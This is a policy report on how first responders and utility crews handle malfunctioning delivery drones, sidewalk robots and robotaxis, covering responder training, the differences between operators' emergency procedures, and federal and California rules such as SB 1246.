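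Accounts of the Michigan crash differ on which wire caught the drone. DTE told CBS News that it was an electric line (*Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home*), while Kimmins (2026) mentions only the fibre-optic cable in *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*. The drone probably touched both. A firefighter on the street may not be able to tell the two apart, and should treat every wire as live until the utility says otherwise.

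### Other drone crashes

In November 2025, an Amazon drone hit an internet cable in Waco, Texas. Amazon paid for the repair and reported the incident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. The utility in such a case is an internet provider, which dispatchers may be less used to calling than the power company.

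A month earlier, two Amazon drones had flown into a stationary crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and one caught fire on the ground, Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported. Another Amazon drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026 and started a small grass fire, according to OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026).

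Three of these five incidents involved a fire, counting the one in Queensland. The true share is probably lower, since a burning drone is more likely to make the news, but it is high enough that firefighters should expect a crashed drone to burn.

Such crashes are rare for now. Amazon says it makes nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day. At that pace, a rate of one crash per million deliveries would mean a crash every five or six months across its network, and any single utility would hardly ever see one. At ten times the volume, there would be a crash every two or three weeks.

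### Why police may not bring down a drone

A police officer may be allowed to drive a robotaxi out of the road but not to bring down a malfunctioning drone. US law treats drones as aircraft, and a federal statute (18 USC Section 32) prohibits destroying aircraft in flight.

An officer could use a gentler method, such as jamming the drone's radio link, sending it false signals or hacking into its controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that these methods may break laws on communications, satellite operations and computer fraud. Even intercepting a drone's signals to find out who is flying it may count as wiretapping.

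Until recently, only federal agencies had an exemption. On 18 December 2025, President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act, which extends the exemption to state and local police and prison officers who complete federal training, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). The Act does not cover firefighters, paramedics or utility workers.

The detailed rules took effect on 1 July 2026 and create two levels of certification. An officer who passes an online course may detect and track drones and warn their operators. An officer must complete a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama to disable or seize one. An officer with only the online certificate may not disable a drone "even in an emergency", according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

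By 1 July, the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies. The centre gave priority to cities hosting World Cup matches, so an officer elsewhere who encounters a stray delivery drone is very unlikely to have the training.

Even a fully certified officer would struggle to use these powers against a sudden malfunction, such as a delivery drone losing its way over a house fire. The agency must notify the FBI at least 30 days before an operation and submit a signed plan at least a week before. It must also tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on its equipment, or as soon as practically possible. Knowingly skipping the required coordination can bring a fine of up to $100,000 per violation. These rules suit a stadium or a prison, where police can plan for drones in advance.

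The officer must also decide that the drone is a credible threat, and respond proportionately. Credible threats would probably include a heavy drone dropping towards a crowd, but not a malfunctioning one hovering over an empty car park.

Drones should be treated differently from cars because a drone that loses power falls on whatever is below instead of staying on the road. Police who disabled an 80-pound drone over a busy street could cause the injury they were trying to prevent. The sensible response is usually to clear the ground underneath, ask the operator to land the drone somewhere safe and warn air traffic control if a helicopter is due.

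The local powers may change again. They expire at the end of 2031, according to an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which regulates the radio spectrum. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the commission to reconsider four of its counter-drone decisions, partly because it disputes how the commission's staff interpreted the rules on jamming (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026).

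Once a drone has crashed, removing it is much simpler. In Huntington Woods, DTE and Amazon took the drone off the roof before the FAA opened its investigation. A crew that has time should photograph the wreck before moving it, because investigators may need to know where it lay and which wires it touched.

### Delivery robots

Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry food and parcels along pavements. A broken one is usually just in the way, but on 15 January 2026 one stopped on a railway crossing in Miami and a passenger train destroyed it.

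The robot belonged to Coco Robotics. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) reports that it had been stuck for about 15 minutes and that Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure". Nobody reported an injury, according to a letter from Florida congressman Patronis (2026) to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) places the collision in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday. The other accounts agree on Miami and Thursday 15 January, so Local 10 was probably describing the same collision.

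A witness told Fox Business, in *SEE IT*, that a food courier had contacted Coco, the operator, to say where the robot was minutes before the train arrived. But a company can't drive a robot with failed hardware off the tracks, and its staff may be too far away to collect it in time.

Calling the railway was more urgent, because only the railway could stop the train. American crossings have a blue sign with an emergency number and a code that identifies the crossing. An officer who finds a robot on the tracks should call that number first, then the robot's operator. Carrying the robot off the tracks might be faster than either call, but nobody should step onto the tracks to save a robot unless the railway has confirmed that no train is coming.

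An officer has more freedom when the robot is not on the tracks. The federal law that protects aircraft does not apply to a robot on the pavement, so the officer should normally be able to lift or drag it away under the ordinary power to clear an obstruction. The officer may still have to justify any damage, and moving a loaded robot may take two people. Because the robot could drive straight back once released, it makes sense to leave it behind a barrier or facing a wall until the operator confirms that it is off.

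A police cordon is harder for a delivery robot's software to handle, because police hang tape at a height meant to stop people and a low robot may fit underneath. An officer can usually block the robot by standing in front of it, since it has to avoid pedestrians to work on a pavement. This keeps the robot away from the evidence but occupies the officer until someone takes it away or its operator turns it round.

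To find a robot's operator, responders usually start with the company name on its body. They should not count on a stop button, because designs vary and looking for one takes time. They can't count on a quick answer from the company either. California's rule that operators answer emergency calls within 30 seconds applies to companies running vehicles under DMV permits for public roads, so it doesn't cover a robot that operates without one.

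### Utility crews and robotaxis

Utility crews have almost no control over a robotaxi that drives up to a power line, although they have complete control over the line itself. During the substation fire in San Francisco in December 2025, firefighters rather than a utility crew moved the Waymo car blocking the street. Cases involving utility crews are hard to find in public records. None of the 19 early entries in Austin's log came from a utility crew, but a crew that waits ten minutes for a robotaxi to leave may see no reason to tell the city.

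California's law does not name utility workers among the officials who may give emergency directions. A utility could argue that its crews qualify, because the definition in the text on GovBuddy "includes, but is not limited to" dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. Changes that take effect in July 2028 weaken that argument. They add traffic and parking staff by name for some purposes, which suggests that workers outside the named groups are not covered automatically. The added staff must come from a public agency, so a traffic controller employed by a city-owned utility might count, but one employed by a private company such as PG&E would not.

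Only police and firefighters get access to a driverless car's on-board override, so a utility worker would have no right to drive the car even if they counted as an official. Operators of driverless heavy trucks don't have to give anyone that access, so when a crew is working beside a freeway, even the police may have to rely on the operator's phone line.

A utility crew can ask the operator for help directly, through the car's voice link or the company's phone line. The law doesn't prohibit the operator from helping, and a request to keep a car still should be easier to grant than a request to drive it. If that fails, the crew can call 911. A dispatcher counts as an official and can order the operator to immobilise or move the car, or send a geofencing message to keep others away. When there is immediate danger, one worker should call 911 while another tries the operator.

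**Downed lines.** A crew that suspects a robotaxi is touching a live wire should stay back and ask the operator to immobilise the car, so that it doesn't drive off with the wire caught underneath. Crews usually keep a robotaxi still by opening a door, but they should not do so here, because someone who touches the car while standing on the ground could complete the circuit. Any passengers should normally stay inside until the utility has cut the power, unless the car is on fire. The operator can tell them this through the cabin speakers, which is safer than sending a worker to the window.

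**Gas leaks.** It may be safer to get the passengers out on foot, leave the car where it is and have a dispatcher turn other vehicles away, because the car's electrical equipment or a tow truck's engine could ignite the gas. The gas crew should decide, since it has the instruments to measure how far the gas has spread.

**Work zones.** Most utility work is planned, so crews cannot rely on a geofencing message. The utility can send operators the location and hours of the closure beforehand, but it still has to protect its workers from cars that enter anyway. Three Waymo cars drove into the closure near Burlingame, so cones alone look like poor protection. A heavy truck parked between the traffic and the workers is a better safeguard because it can stop a car whose software has misread the cones.

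From July 2028, operators must send technicians to stuck vehicles, so a call from a utility crew will matter more. Notice of an incident can reach the operator "electronically or otherwise" and does not have to come from an official, so a line worker's phone call should be enough.

A crew that calls the operator for a technician should also ask 911 to make the same request. The DMV's guidelines on how quickly a technician should arrive will cover only requests from officials and 911 centres, so an operator could respond slowly to the crew's own call without missing any target.

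## Training responders

California law gives police officers and firefighters access to a driverless car's override, but this is of little use to someone who has never seen the controls. The US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025), which supports local policing, says the basic skills for an officer are recognising a driverless vehicle, signalling it to stop, making sure it stays still and finding out who owns it.

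*First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025), written for the Texas Department of Transportation, divides responders' work with these vehicles into 19 situations, including a traffic stop, a pursuit, a battery fire, an incapacitated passenger and traffic duty in a school zone. Few people need to master all 19. A paramedic mostly needs to know how to reach the passenger, and a dispatcher needs to know each operator's phone number and the right way to close a street. Patrol officers probably have the most to learn, because if someone has to drive the car away, it will usually be a police officer.

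### What officers said they needed

For *Public Safety Considerations for Automated Driving System (ADS) Deployment* (2025), Trimble, Baker and colleagues surveyed 378 people from police and other first responder agencies. They also held focus groups, then 17 online sessions with specialists in subjects such as crash investigation and police training.

According to the COPS Office, which published the white paper with Virginia Tech's transportation institute and the International Association of Chiefs of Police, officers wanted to know how to disable or park a vehicle so that it would not endanger a scene, whether it was electric, and who would be at fault in a crash. One officer said they would gather more evidence about the vehicle's features to work out whether a person or the software had caused the collision.

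Participants also worried about directing driverless cars in traffic. One wanted training in "what that vehicle may be trying to sense from you". Another suggested that officers might one day need standard equipment and gestures that the software could recognise. Trefz and colleagues reported that responders and developers at a meeting in Texas in April 2024 had a similar concern, that the hand signals in the state's rules might not work on driverless cars.

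Retraining officers to suit the software would be a large job, because every officer in a city would have to learn and remember new gestures. It makes more sense for operators to test their software on the signals officers already use. Tesla's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) says its robotaxi is designed to respond to clearly visible hand signals, and Waymo makes a similar claim about its cars. Police in Austin have found that Waymo's cars respond to hand signals much less reliably than the company claims.

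Responders in Texas also asked for conspicuous markings identifying a driverless car and giving its operator's phone number. Industry representatives objected that people might drive strangely around a marked car. That is a fair concern about markings that other drivers can read from the next lane, but it hardly applies to a phone number beside the door handle.

### How operators teach

An operator's training for responders starts with its first responder interaction plan. Waymo's and Zoox's plans are each more than 30 pages long, too long for an officer to read for the first time during an emergency. The Culver City Police Department's training bulletin *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (August 2024) referred officers to a printed guidebook in the watch commander's office, which is useful before a shift but not on the road.

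Operators also hold sessions with real vehicles. Waymo (2024) reported that it had trained more than 15,000 responders from over 75 agencies by the end of that year. It has since reported more than 35,000, all trained in person. Tesla offers in-person or online sessions to responders who request them by email, according to its *First Responder Information for Robotaxi*.

Zoox held a session for 20 police officers, firefighters and other responders in Las Vegas in 2024. According to Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*, which summarises a Washington Post report, one responder asked whether they could shut the vehicle off themselves and was told that they couldn't yet, but that Zoox was working on it. Zoox's plan of September 2025 still offered no way to do so. Such sessions may be most valuable when the operator takes questions like this back to its engineers.

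Since December 2025, Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, have also offered responders a free online course. It has three modules, takes 30 minutes or less, and offers a certificate to anyone who passes a short quiz (GHSA, 2025). GHSA describes the course as a supplement to the hands-on sessions that Waymo runs before it opens in a new area, and says it is intended for tow-truck operators as well as police, fire and ambulance crews. Some roadside assistance crews in Texas had told Trefz and colleagues that the companies' joint training left them out.

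Responders get the rest of their instruction from labels on the vehicle. For an officer with no training, Waymo's QR code is more useful than Tesla's because it leads to a person who can explain what to do, while Tesla's leads to a manual.

### The same tasks in two plans

Waymo's plan for its Jaguar and Zoox's plan for its purpose-built vehicle give different instructions for nearly every urgent task.

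| Task | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door | Ask staff to unlock it, or break a window | Press the button on the door. If that fails, break the glass beside it and pull the release handle |
| End self-driving mode | Phone, or press a button on the steering wheel, then ask staff to authorise manual mode | Ask remote staff or a Zoox team at the scene |
| Cut high-voltage power | Lift the rear seat, turn a key to "off" and remove it | Responders have no way to do this |
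| Cut 12-volt power | Cut a section out of each of two cables under the hood | Responders have no way to do this |
| Deal with a battery fire | Use large volumes of water, or consider letting the battery burn while protecting the surroundings | Apply water continuously, possibly as much as 40,000 gallons |

Normally, a responder can open a Zoox vehicle's door by pressing a button, without calling anyone. After a crash, the powered doors work for about five minutes. Once the power runs out, someone has to hold the release handle up while forcing the right-hand door open. A crew that has practised only with the button would have to work out the manual release with injured passengers inside.

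The difference in high-voltage disconnects is more dangerous. Waymo's Jaguar has its disconnect under the rear seat, so a firefighter trained on that car might look in the same place on a Zoox. The Zoox has no switch there for responders, and its high-voltage batteries sit beneath the passenger seats. If the airbags have deployed, the Zoox should disconnect its high-voltage supply within five seconds. Otherwise only Zoox's staff can disconnect it, and crews have to assume the system is live.

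Experience with an ordinary Jaguar could mislead a firefighter, because Waymo's version has an extra 12-volt battery in the trunk that powers parts of the self-driving system, in addition to the one under the hood.

Procedures differ at other companies. Tesla has crews make two cuts in a marked loop of wire under the hood and remove the piece between them. If they cannot open the hood, they can reach a loop by breaking the fixed rear window on the right side. Motional's Ioniq 5 robotaxi has a red button that responders can press to turn off autonomous mode, whereas Waymo's and Zoox's staff have to authorise this step or do it themselves.

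Vehicles from the same company can also differ. Zoox tests its software in Toyota Highlanders, where an "A" above the picture of the car on the display means that autonomous mode is still on (Zoox, 2025). The company's purpose-built vehicle uses coloured lights on the outside. An officer has to identify both the company and the model to know which signal to look for.

### Whether training works

No published study appears to have examined whether trained responders move a driverless car faster or more safely than untrained ones. Nearly all the available evidence consists of operators' counts and trainees' opinions. *A review of first responders and autonomous vehicles* examined 74 articles and concluded that researchers had overlooked how responders and the vehicles interact.

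*Preparing First Responder Stakeholders for ADAS and ADS Deployments* (Trimble and Faulkner, 2024) describes the closest thing to a trial, a pilot of one course in two forms. Five people attended a half-day session with vehicles, and six took an online version that the researchers lengthened from one hour to as much as two to allow discussion. The feedback was "overwhelmingly positive". Trainees liked seeing how the technology varied between vehicles, and they found instructors who had worked as first responders more credible. But positive feedback from 11 people cannot show that the course improved anyone's performance, especially since the agencies chose to take part.

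The testing company TÜV SÜD compared Waymo's training programme with an industry guideline and found it "consistent with industry standards", according to Gov1's *Accreditors*. This is evidence that the programme covers the expected subjects, but little evidence that a firefighter who attended two years ago could still open the car.

On the night of the Austin shooting, one officer contacted Waymo at once and quickly cleared a car, but other responders waved at a queue of the company's cars for several minutes before anyone called Waymo. This would be weak evidence that training helps if the first officer had taken a course and the others had not, but no public account describes their training.

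A fire department could test its training properly at little cost. It could park a robotaxi across a training yard, send in crews without warning, and time how long they take to reach the operator, secure the car and clear the way. The test would compare crews who had attended a hands-on session, crews who had taken the online course, and crews who had only the labels on the car. Repeating the drill six months later would show how much they had forgotten. In 2025, Trefz and colleagues called for something similar, with responders trying out the recommended procedures on working vehicles in simulated emergencies.

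Training also cannot fix the operator's failures. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers knew which number to call but had to wait on hold.

### Why the knowledge fades

Suppose a department trains all 1,000 of its officers before robotaxis arrive, then replaces a tenth of them each year. If it doesn't train the new recruits, about 270 officers will be untrained after three years. An operator's running total of people trained still includes those who have left, so it increasingly overstates the number of trained people on duty.

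Responders who stay in the job will rarely use what they learned. Waymo's cars interfere with emergency work in Austin about twice a week, at the upper estimate. If two responders deal with each incident, and the city has 2,500 police officers and firefighters, the average responder will deal with one about every 12 years. Responders on some beats will handle many more cases than others, but most will encounter their first stuck robotaxi long after the course.

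Responders' training goes out of date as the vehicles change. *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles*, by a journalist who took most of the online course, says the course teaches people to recognise a white Jaguar with a large sensor array on its roof. Waymo now publishes a separate guide for a newer vehicle, the Ojai. Tesla's plan for the Model Y was at version 1.3 by April 2026, and it tells responders to check for the latest version because some procedures can change. An officer trained to drive a Model Y away would need different training for the Cybercab.

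Even small details can confuse a trained person. California officials may describe an emergency closure by street address, but Tesla asks callers for longitude and latitude in its plan. The same page gives two different ways to request a closure, through Tesla's first responder line and through roadside assistance.

Responders have more to learn when several companies operate in the same city. Trefz and colleagues warned that there could be more plans than responders can keep track of. Some companies did not reply to the researchers' requests for information, and the team recommended contact details that would still work after an employee left.

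The details go out of date quickly, so a short course should concentrate on the few steps that suit almost any robotaxi: assuming that a stationary car may still be on, chocking the wheels, and calling the operator early. Dispatch centres could keep the current plans and read the remaining steps to crews over the radio. A dispatcher who handles every robotaxi call in a city will get far more practice than the average officer.

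### A common standard

The closest thing to a national standard in the United States is a best practice on first responders from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group that first published it in 2020. The revised edition, AVSC (2024), ranks situations by severity of risk and includes a checklist. TÜV SÜD used this edition to assess Waymo.

According to Automotive Fleet's *AVSC Publishes Guide for Automated Vehicle Interactions with First Responders*, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) made 36 recommendations, including that every developer publish an interaction plan, keep it current and make training available. A common format for these plans helps firefighters find the right page, but the instructions can still differ between companies. Waymo and Zoox could both follow the format while one tells crews to turn a key and the other tells them to call.

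Trefz and colleagues suggested the single hazardous materials guidebook used by North American fire crews as a better model for responders. It groups substances that require the same response, so crews do not need a separate procedure for every chemical. A robotaxi guide could likewise group vehicles by whether responders can cut the power and whether anyone can drive them by hand. It would still need frequent updates, but a new vehicle model would usually fit an existing group. The guide would be simpler still if manufacturers used the same controls.

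The study also recommended a single course for Texas responders and an online library of every operator's plan. As of April 2025, neither the state's police commission nor its fire commission had published a training standard for driverless vehicles. More than a year earlier, the Minnesota Department of Public Safety (2024) had presented its own training programme as a step towards a national curriculum.

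### Certification in California

Since July 2026, California has required operators whose vehicles have an on-board override to train police and firefighters to use it, and to update the training as needed. According to the text of SB 1246 on GovBuddy, from 1 July 2028 the state's Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training (POST) must write uniform requirements for that training and for the operators' written guidance, and set up a process to review and certify both.

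The certification could remove some needless differences between courses, but it concerns manual overrides, so an operator whose vehicle has none, such as Zoox, could argue that it has nothing to submit. Crews may find that vehicle the hardest to deal with. The law has no provision for what happens if POST refuses to certify a course. It also sets no deadline for POST to finish the requirements, so the first certified training may arrive well after July 2028.

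POST must separately create at least one voluntary course for police officers. It will cover the state's rules, standard procedures for using overrides and approaching vehicles in an emergency, and how to issue a notice of noncompliance. POST must consult the highway patrol, local police, the State Fire Marshal, dispatch agencies and traffic officials, among others. The law also encourages using operators as instructors where appropriate. Operators know their vehicles best, but someone independent should teach officers how to issue the notices.

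POST may charge operators enough to cover the reasonable cost of setting the requirements and certifying their training. The fee provision does not appear to cover the police course, which is in a different section of state law. No clause funds the hours that officers and firefighters spend in either kind of training.

Paramedics and dispatchers can give operators emergency directions, but the law does not require operators to train them, and the new course is only for police. A city that wants its dispatchers to practise closing streets to robotaxis will have to arrange its own session and pay for the dispatchers' time.

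## Who can set and enforce the operators' duties

A city can train its own dispatchers, but it usually can't decide how many people an operator must employ to answer their calls. In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle, and states like California decide whether it may carry passengers. Cities deal with the vehicles that get stuck, but mostly have to take their complaints to the state or federal government.

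When Waymo applied in 2026 to carry passengers in more of California, San Diego's transit agency filed a protest with the California Public Utilities Commission. Citing the San Francisco blackout, the agency said it feared that stopped cars would block its buses and trolley tracks. It also argued that cities should have a say in whether robotaxis come. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff set both objections aside because they could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the commission's existing rules. Road safety was a matter for the DMV, and local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. Staff approved the expansion on 14 August.

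The protest may still have had some effect. In May, commission staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during "operational disruptions" and approved the plan only after Waymo answered. The transit agency had raised the blackout three months earlier, but the commission did not say whether that prompted the question.

Other objections have also failed. The commission approved Waymo's paid driverless service in August 2023, seven months after San Francisco's transportation authority asked it not to. SB 915, a bill Senator Dave Cortese proposed in 2024, would have required operators to get local authorisation before carrying passengers in a city, but it never left the Assembly's transportation committee.

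Waymo argues that local control would create a patchwork of rules. This is a real problem in the Bay Area, where a short ride can cross several cities. But the argument is much weaker against letting cities enforce one statewide rule, which is roughly what California chose to do in 2026.

### Federal recalls and guidance

NHTSA's strongest lever is the recall, which obliges a company to fix a safety defect in every affected vehicle. An early case was tiny. Software errors switched off the automated driving system in a car run by Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, and the car hit barriers in the road. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, the recall covered three vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the company's correction to its code. Waymo's 2026 recall over freeway work zones followed 13 incidents and was its fleet's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis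 Off Highways?*

A recall works best when a company can correct the fault in software. It is a poor remedy for an understaffed emergency line, because there may be nothing wrong with the car. A recall also doesn't guarantee that the correction will work. Waymo's didn't keep its cars out of the Burlingame work zone in November.

In its letter of 8 July, NHTSA (2026) came close to treating interference with first responders as a vehicle fault. It called the inability to detect emergency scenes and respond properly a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design cannot handle the situation. This wording makes it harder for a company to blame bad luck, but the letter did not declare a safety defect, which is the legal basis for a recall. The letter named no company, although Axios thought Waymo was plainly the target.

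The letter also set no deadline for a solution. NHTSA promised to schedule meetings by the end of July at which developers would present their solutions, but the headline of Popa (2026), *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, gave that date as the deadline for a solution. NHTSA said it would keep using its enforcement powers against companies that did not address serious safety concerns, but it did not threaten a particular penalty.

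NHTSA does not appear to have published what the companies proposed at those meetings. Its next public steps concerned guidance and exemptions. At the end of July, the agency opened a docket for comments on new guidance covering emergency responders, remote assistance and what should happen after a crash, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The guidance will be the first update to federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017. The meetings did not prompt it, because NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, already listed it as work in progress.

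Cities can comment on NHTSA's guidance like anyone else. NACTO, which represents more than 100 cities and transit agencies, asked NHTSA in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) to address crews' inability to move the vehicles quickly from emergency scenes and to say what it expects of remote assistance. The guidance is voluntary, so an operator could ignore it without breaking the law even if NHTSA accepts every suggestion.

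A binding standard will take longer. NHTSA has begun a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry standards body to develop national performance standards. Federal law requires such standards to be objective, so a test must give the same result whoever runs it. This is fairly easy to achieve for brakes, but a test of whether a car responds sensibly to a fire scene would have to specify the smoke, the hoses and the position of every firefighter. A company could then train its software to pass that particular test.

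NHTSA can also set conditions when it exempts an unusual vehicle from existing standards. On 30 July, it allowed Zoox to operate 2,500 of its vehicles for two years under enhanced oversight, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Through an exemption, the agency can ask how crews will move a vehicle before thousands of them are on the street. It could start with Zoox's vehicle, because responders cannot drive it or release its parking brake.

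### Representative Mullin's bill

Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would make some of these expectations national law, including standard emergency protocols, a 24-hour hotline and digital closures of emergency areas.

San Francisco's mayor and Waymo support the bill. Waymo said minimum guidelines would give the industry and public safety agencies a consistent framework, ABC7 San Francisco reported. The company already does much of what the bill would require, so complying should cost Waymo less than it would cost a new competitor.

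The bill would probably change little in California, which already requires an emergency phone line and geofencing messages. Fire departments in states without such rules would gain more. The bill's effect would depend heavily on whether Congress let states keep stricter requirements, because a national standard that barred them could override California's laws.

An earlier bill from Mullin would require companies to release more safety data, including reports of vehicles that stop suddenly or block responders.

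### State permits

A state that issues permits can act faster than the federal government. The California DMV's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway operations took effect six days after the company's cars entered the Burlingame work zone. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the DMV called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

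Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo responded to California's order by suspending freeway rides in every market, which also affected passengers in Phoenix and Miami. Other states benefit from California's caution but have no say in it.

The DMV has used harsher measures against other companies. It suspended Pony.ai's permit after the barrier crash and reinstated it in late 2022 on condition that the cars carried a safety driver. Cruise lost its driverless testing and deployment permits. Such measures are hard to use for small failures, because few regulators would shut down a whole service over one car that blocked a fire engine for four minutes. The DMV's newer power to restrict a fleet is more useful for these cases, because the department can match the restriction to the failure.

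The DMV can also withhold a permit renewal or expansion from an operator that has not certified its compliance with the phone-line and override rules. Heavy trucks are exempt from this requirement, according to the text on GovBuddy. The DMV has more leverage over a company that is growing, as Waymo is, than over one that doesn't want to expand and whose permit is not due for renewal.

### Notices of noncompliance

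Police normally issue traffic tickets to drivers, so they have nobody to ticket when a car has no driver. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the company instead. The notice can cite the state's Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's June 2026 analysis.

The notice from city police gives the state DMV evidence of a violation, and the DMV then decides whether to restrict or suspend the operator's permit.

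Notices could still matter if officers write enough of them. Ten notices for driving past the same kind of street closure would be better evidence than ten entries in a complaint log like Austin's, because an officer would have identified the vehicle and the rule it broke. But finding time to write them will be hardest at a busy emergency scene. Notices also don't cover obstructions that break no traffic rule, such as a robotaxi trapped behind police tape.

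### California's two laws

AB 1777, a bill by Assembly member Phil Ting, created the notices and the duties on emergency calls, overrides and geofencing. It became law in 2024, largely because immobilised cars kept blocking San Francisco's streets. The legislature delayed the duties until July 2026 so the DMV could write regulations. The DMV went through three drafts between April 2025 and February 2026 and adopted the final rules in April 2026.

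AB 1777 did not require the operator to send anyone. Cortese wrote SB 1246 to add that requirement, and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it by 27 votes to 9 in May 2026. After substantial amendments, the Assembly approved it by 65 to 11 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 28 to 7 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September.

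When SB 1246 takes effect in July 2028, it will replace AB 1777's main section with a nearly identical one and add a chapter on technicians, vehicles without manual controls, training and records. Each duty has a different means of enforcement.

| Duty | Starts | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and provide override powers | July 2026 | The DMV may not renew or expand a permit without a certificate of compliance |
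| Direct the fleet out of a closed area within two minutes | July 2026 | The DMV's general power over permits |
| Obey traffic laws | July 2026 for notices | Police issue a notice and the DMV decides what to do |
| Send a technician immediately | July 2028 | A city or county can sue |
| Warn cities about a fleetwide failure | July 2028 | A city or county can sue |
| Avoid obstructing an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician | July 2028 | A city or county can sue |
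| Let remote staff release, move or switch off a vehicle without manual controls | July 2028 | The DMV may not permit deployment |
| Send quarterly records to the DMV | July 2028 | The DMV's general power over permits |

SB 1246 is the first of these two laws to give cities their own means of enforcement. City attorneys and county counsels will be able to ask a court for civil penalties, which go to the city or county that sued. A city cannot impose the penalty itself. The court must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was isolated, and it may also consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

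The right to sue does not cover the duties in AB 1777. If a dispatcher again spends 53 minutes on hold in 2028, the city will have to rely on the DMV to enforce the duty, unless the dispatcher also requested a technician and the company failed to send one. Letting cities sue over the phone line too would have been simpler, since their dispatchers know how long they waited.

According to the law's opening findings, neither the DMV nor the Public Utilities Commission has the job of "comprehensively balancing" the public interests that driverless vehicles affect. That describes San Diego's difficulty quite well. But the law doesn't give the job to anyone else, so a city with a broad complaint will still have to split the complaint between agencies.

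### How a 10-minute limit became a guideline

In the spring of 2026, *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, promised responders "a guaranteed on-site contact within 10 minutes". The bill as then written would have required technicians to reach any incident within that time.

By 18 May, Cortese had replaced the 10-minute rule with a requirement that the DMV set maximum response times by regulation. But the bill itself would have required an operator to clear an obstruction within five minutes if the car could still drive, or within 30 minutes if it needed a technician or tow truck.

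In June, the analysis for the Assembly's transportation committee argued that any fixed limit on arrival time "sets an AV company up for failure" because nobody can predict traffic. It cited 194,547 police-reported crashes in California in 2023 and the 87 hours that the average Los Angeles driver lost to congestion in a year. Over 250 working days with two trips a day, 87 hours comes to about ten minutes of delay per trip, enough to use up a 10-minute limit. But a technician stationed nearby would have a shorter trip than most commuters.

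The committee proposed that the DMV write guidelines instead, and the enacted law took that approach.

The change weakened the duty. Cities can sue if an operator fails to dispatch a technician immediately, but the provision that lets them sue does not mention the guidelines. If a technician leaves at once and arrives an hour later, the operator may have missed the DMV's standard without breaking the rule that a city can enforce. The city could still use the 30-minute limit on obstructing an emergency, but that would not help with a car that blocked a bus route.

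The committee was right that a fixed limit would sometimes be impossible to meet, as it would have been for the Waymo car stranded on Interstate 280. But occasional impossible cases are a better reason to allow exceptions than to drop the limit. Ambulance services often handle this by requiring crews to reach a set share of calls in time, such as 90%. The DMV could write its guidelines the same way, with a shorter limit for dense districts and a longer one for rural roads. An operator could then exceed the limit in a few bad cases and still meet the standard, and its quarterly records would show whether it had.

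### The arguments over SB 1246

Much of the bill's political support came from public safety unions, including California Professional Firefighters and the California Association of Highway Patrolmen. The Teamsters and other labour groups also backed it. SEIU argued that the December blackout showed that the existing rules were "inadequate for the scale of AV deployment already underway". Conklin, speaking for the state's association of cities, said taxpayers should not have to pay to move stalled cars.

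The labour groups also cared about jobs. SEIU argued that since driverless vehicles replace American drivers, the new remote jobs should be in the United States. That argument is coherent as employment policy but has little to do with whether ambulances can get through. The unions got only part of what they wanted, because legislators dropped the requirement for remote assistants.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, submitted objections in April. Its *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) argued that the bill would disrupt two years of work on AB 1777 just as the DMV was finishing its rules. The foundation preferred to see how those rules worked first. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association made a similar argument. Opponents listed in the committee's analysis included Tesla, Zoox, Aurora and the disability group United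 Spinal Association.

Waiting would have been sensible for the duties that the two laws share, because the 30-second rule had been in force for only three months when Newsom signed the bill, too little time to judge it. But AB 1777 did not require operators to send technicians, so another year under it would not have shown how well that duty worked. The delay until 2028 also leaves time to learn from AB 1777 and amend the newer law.

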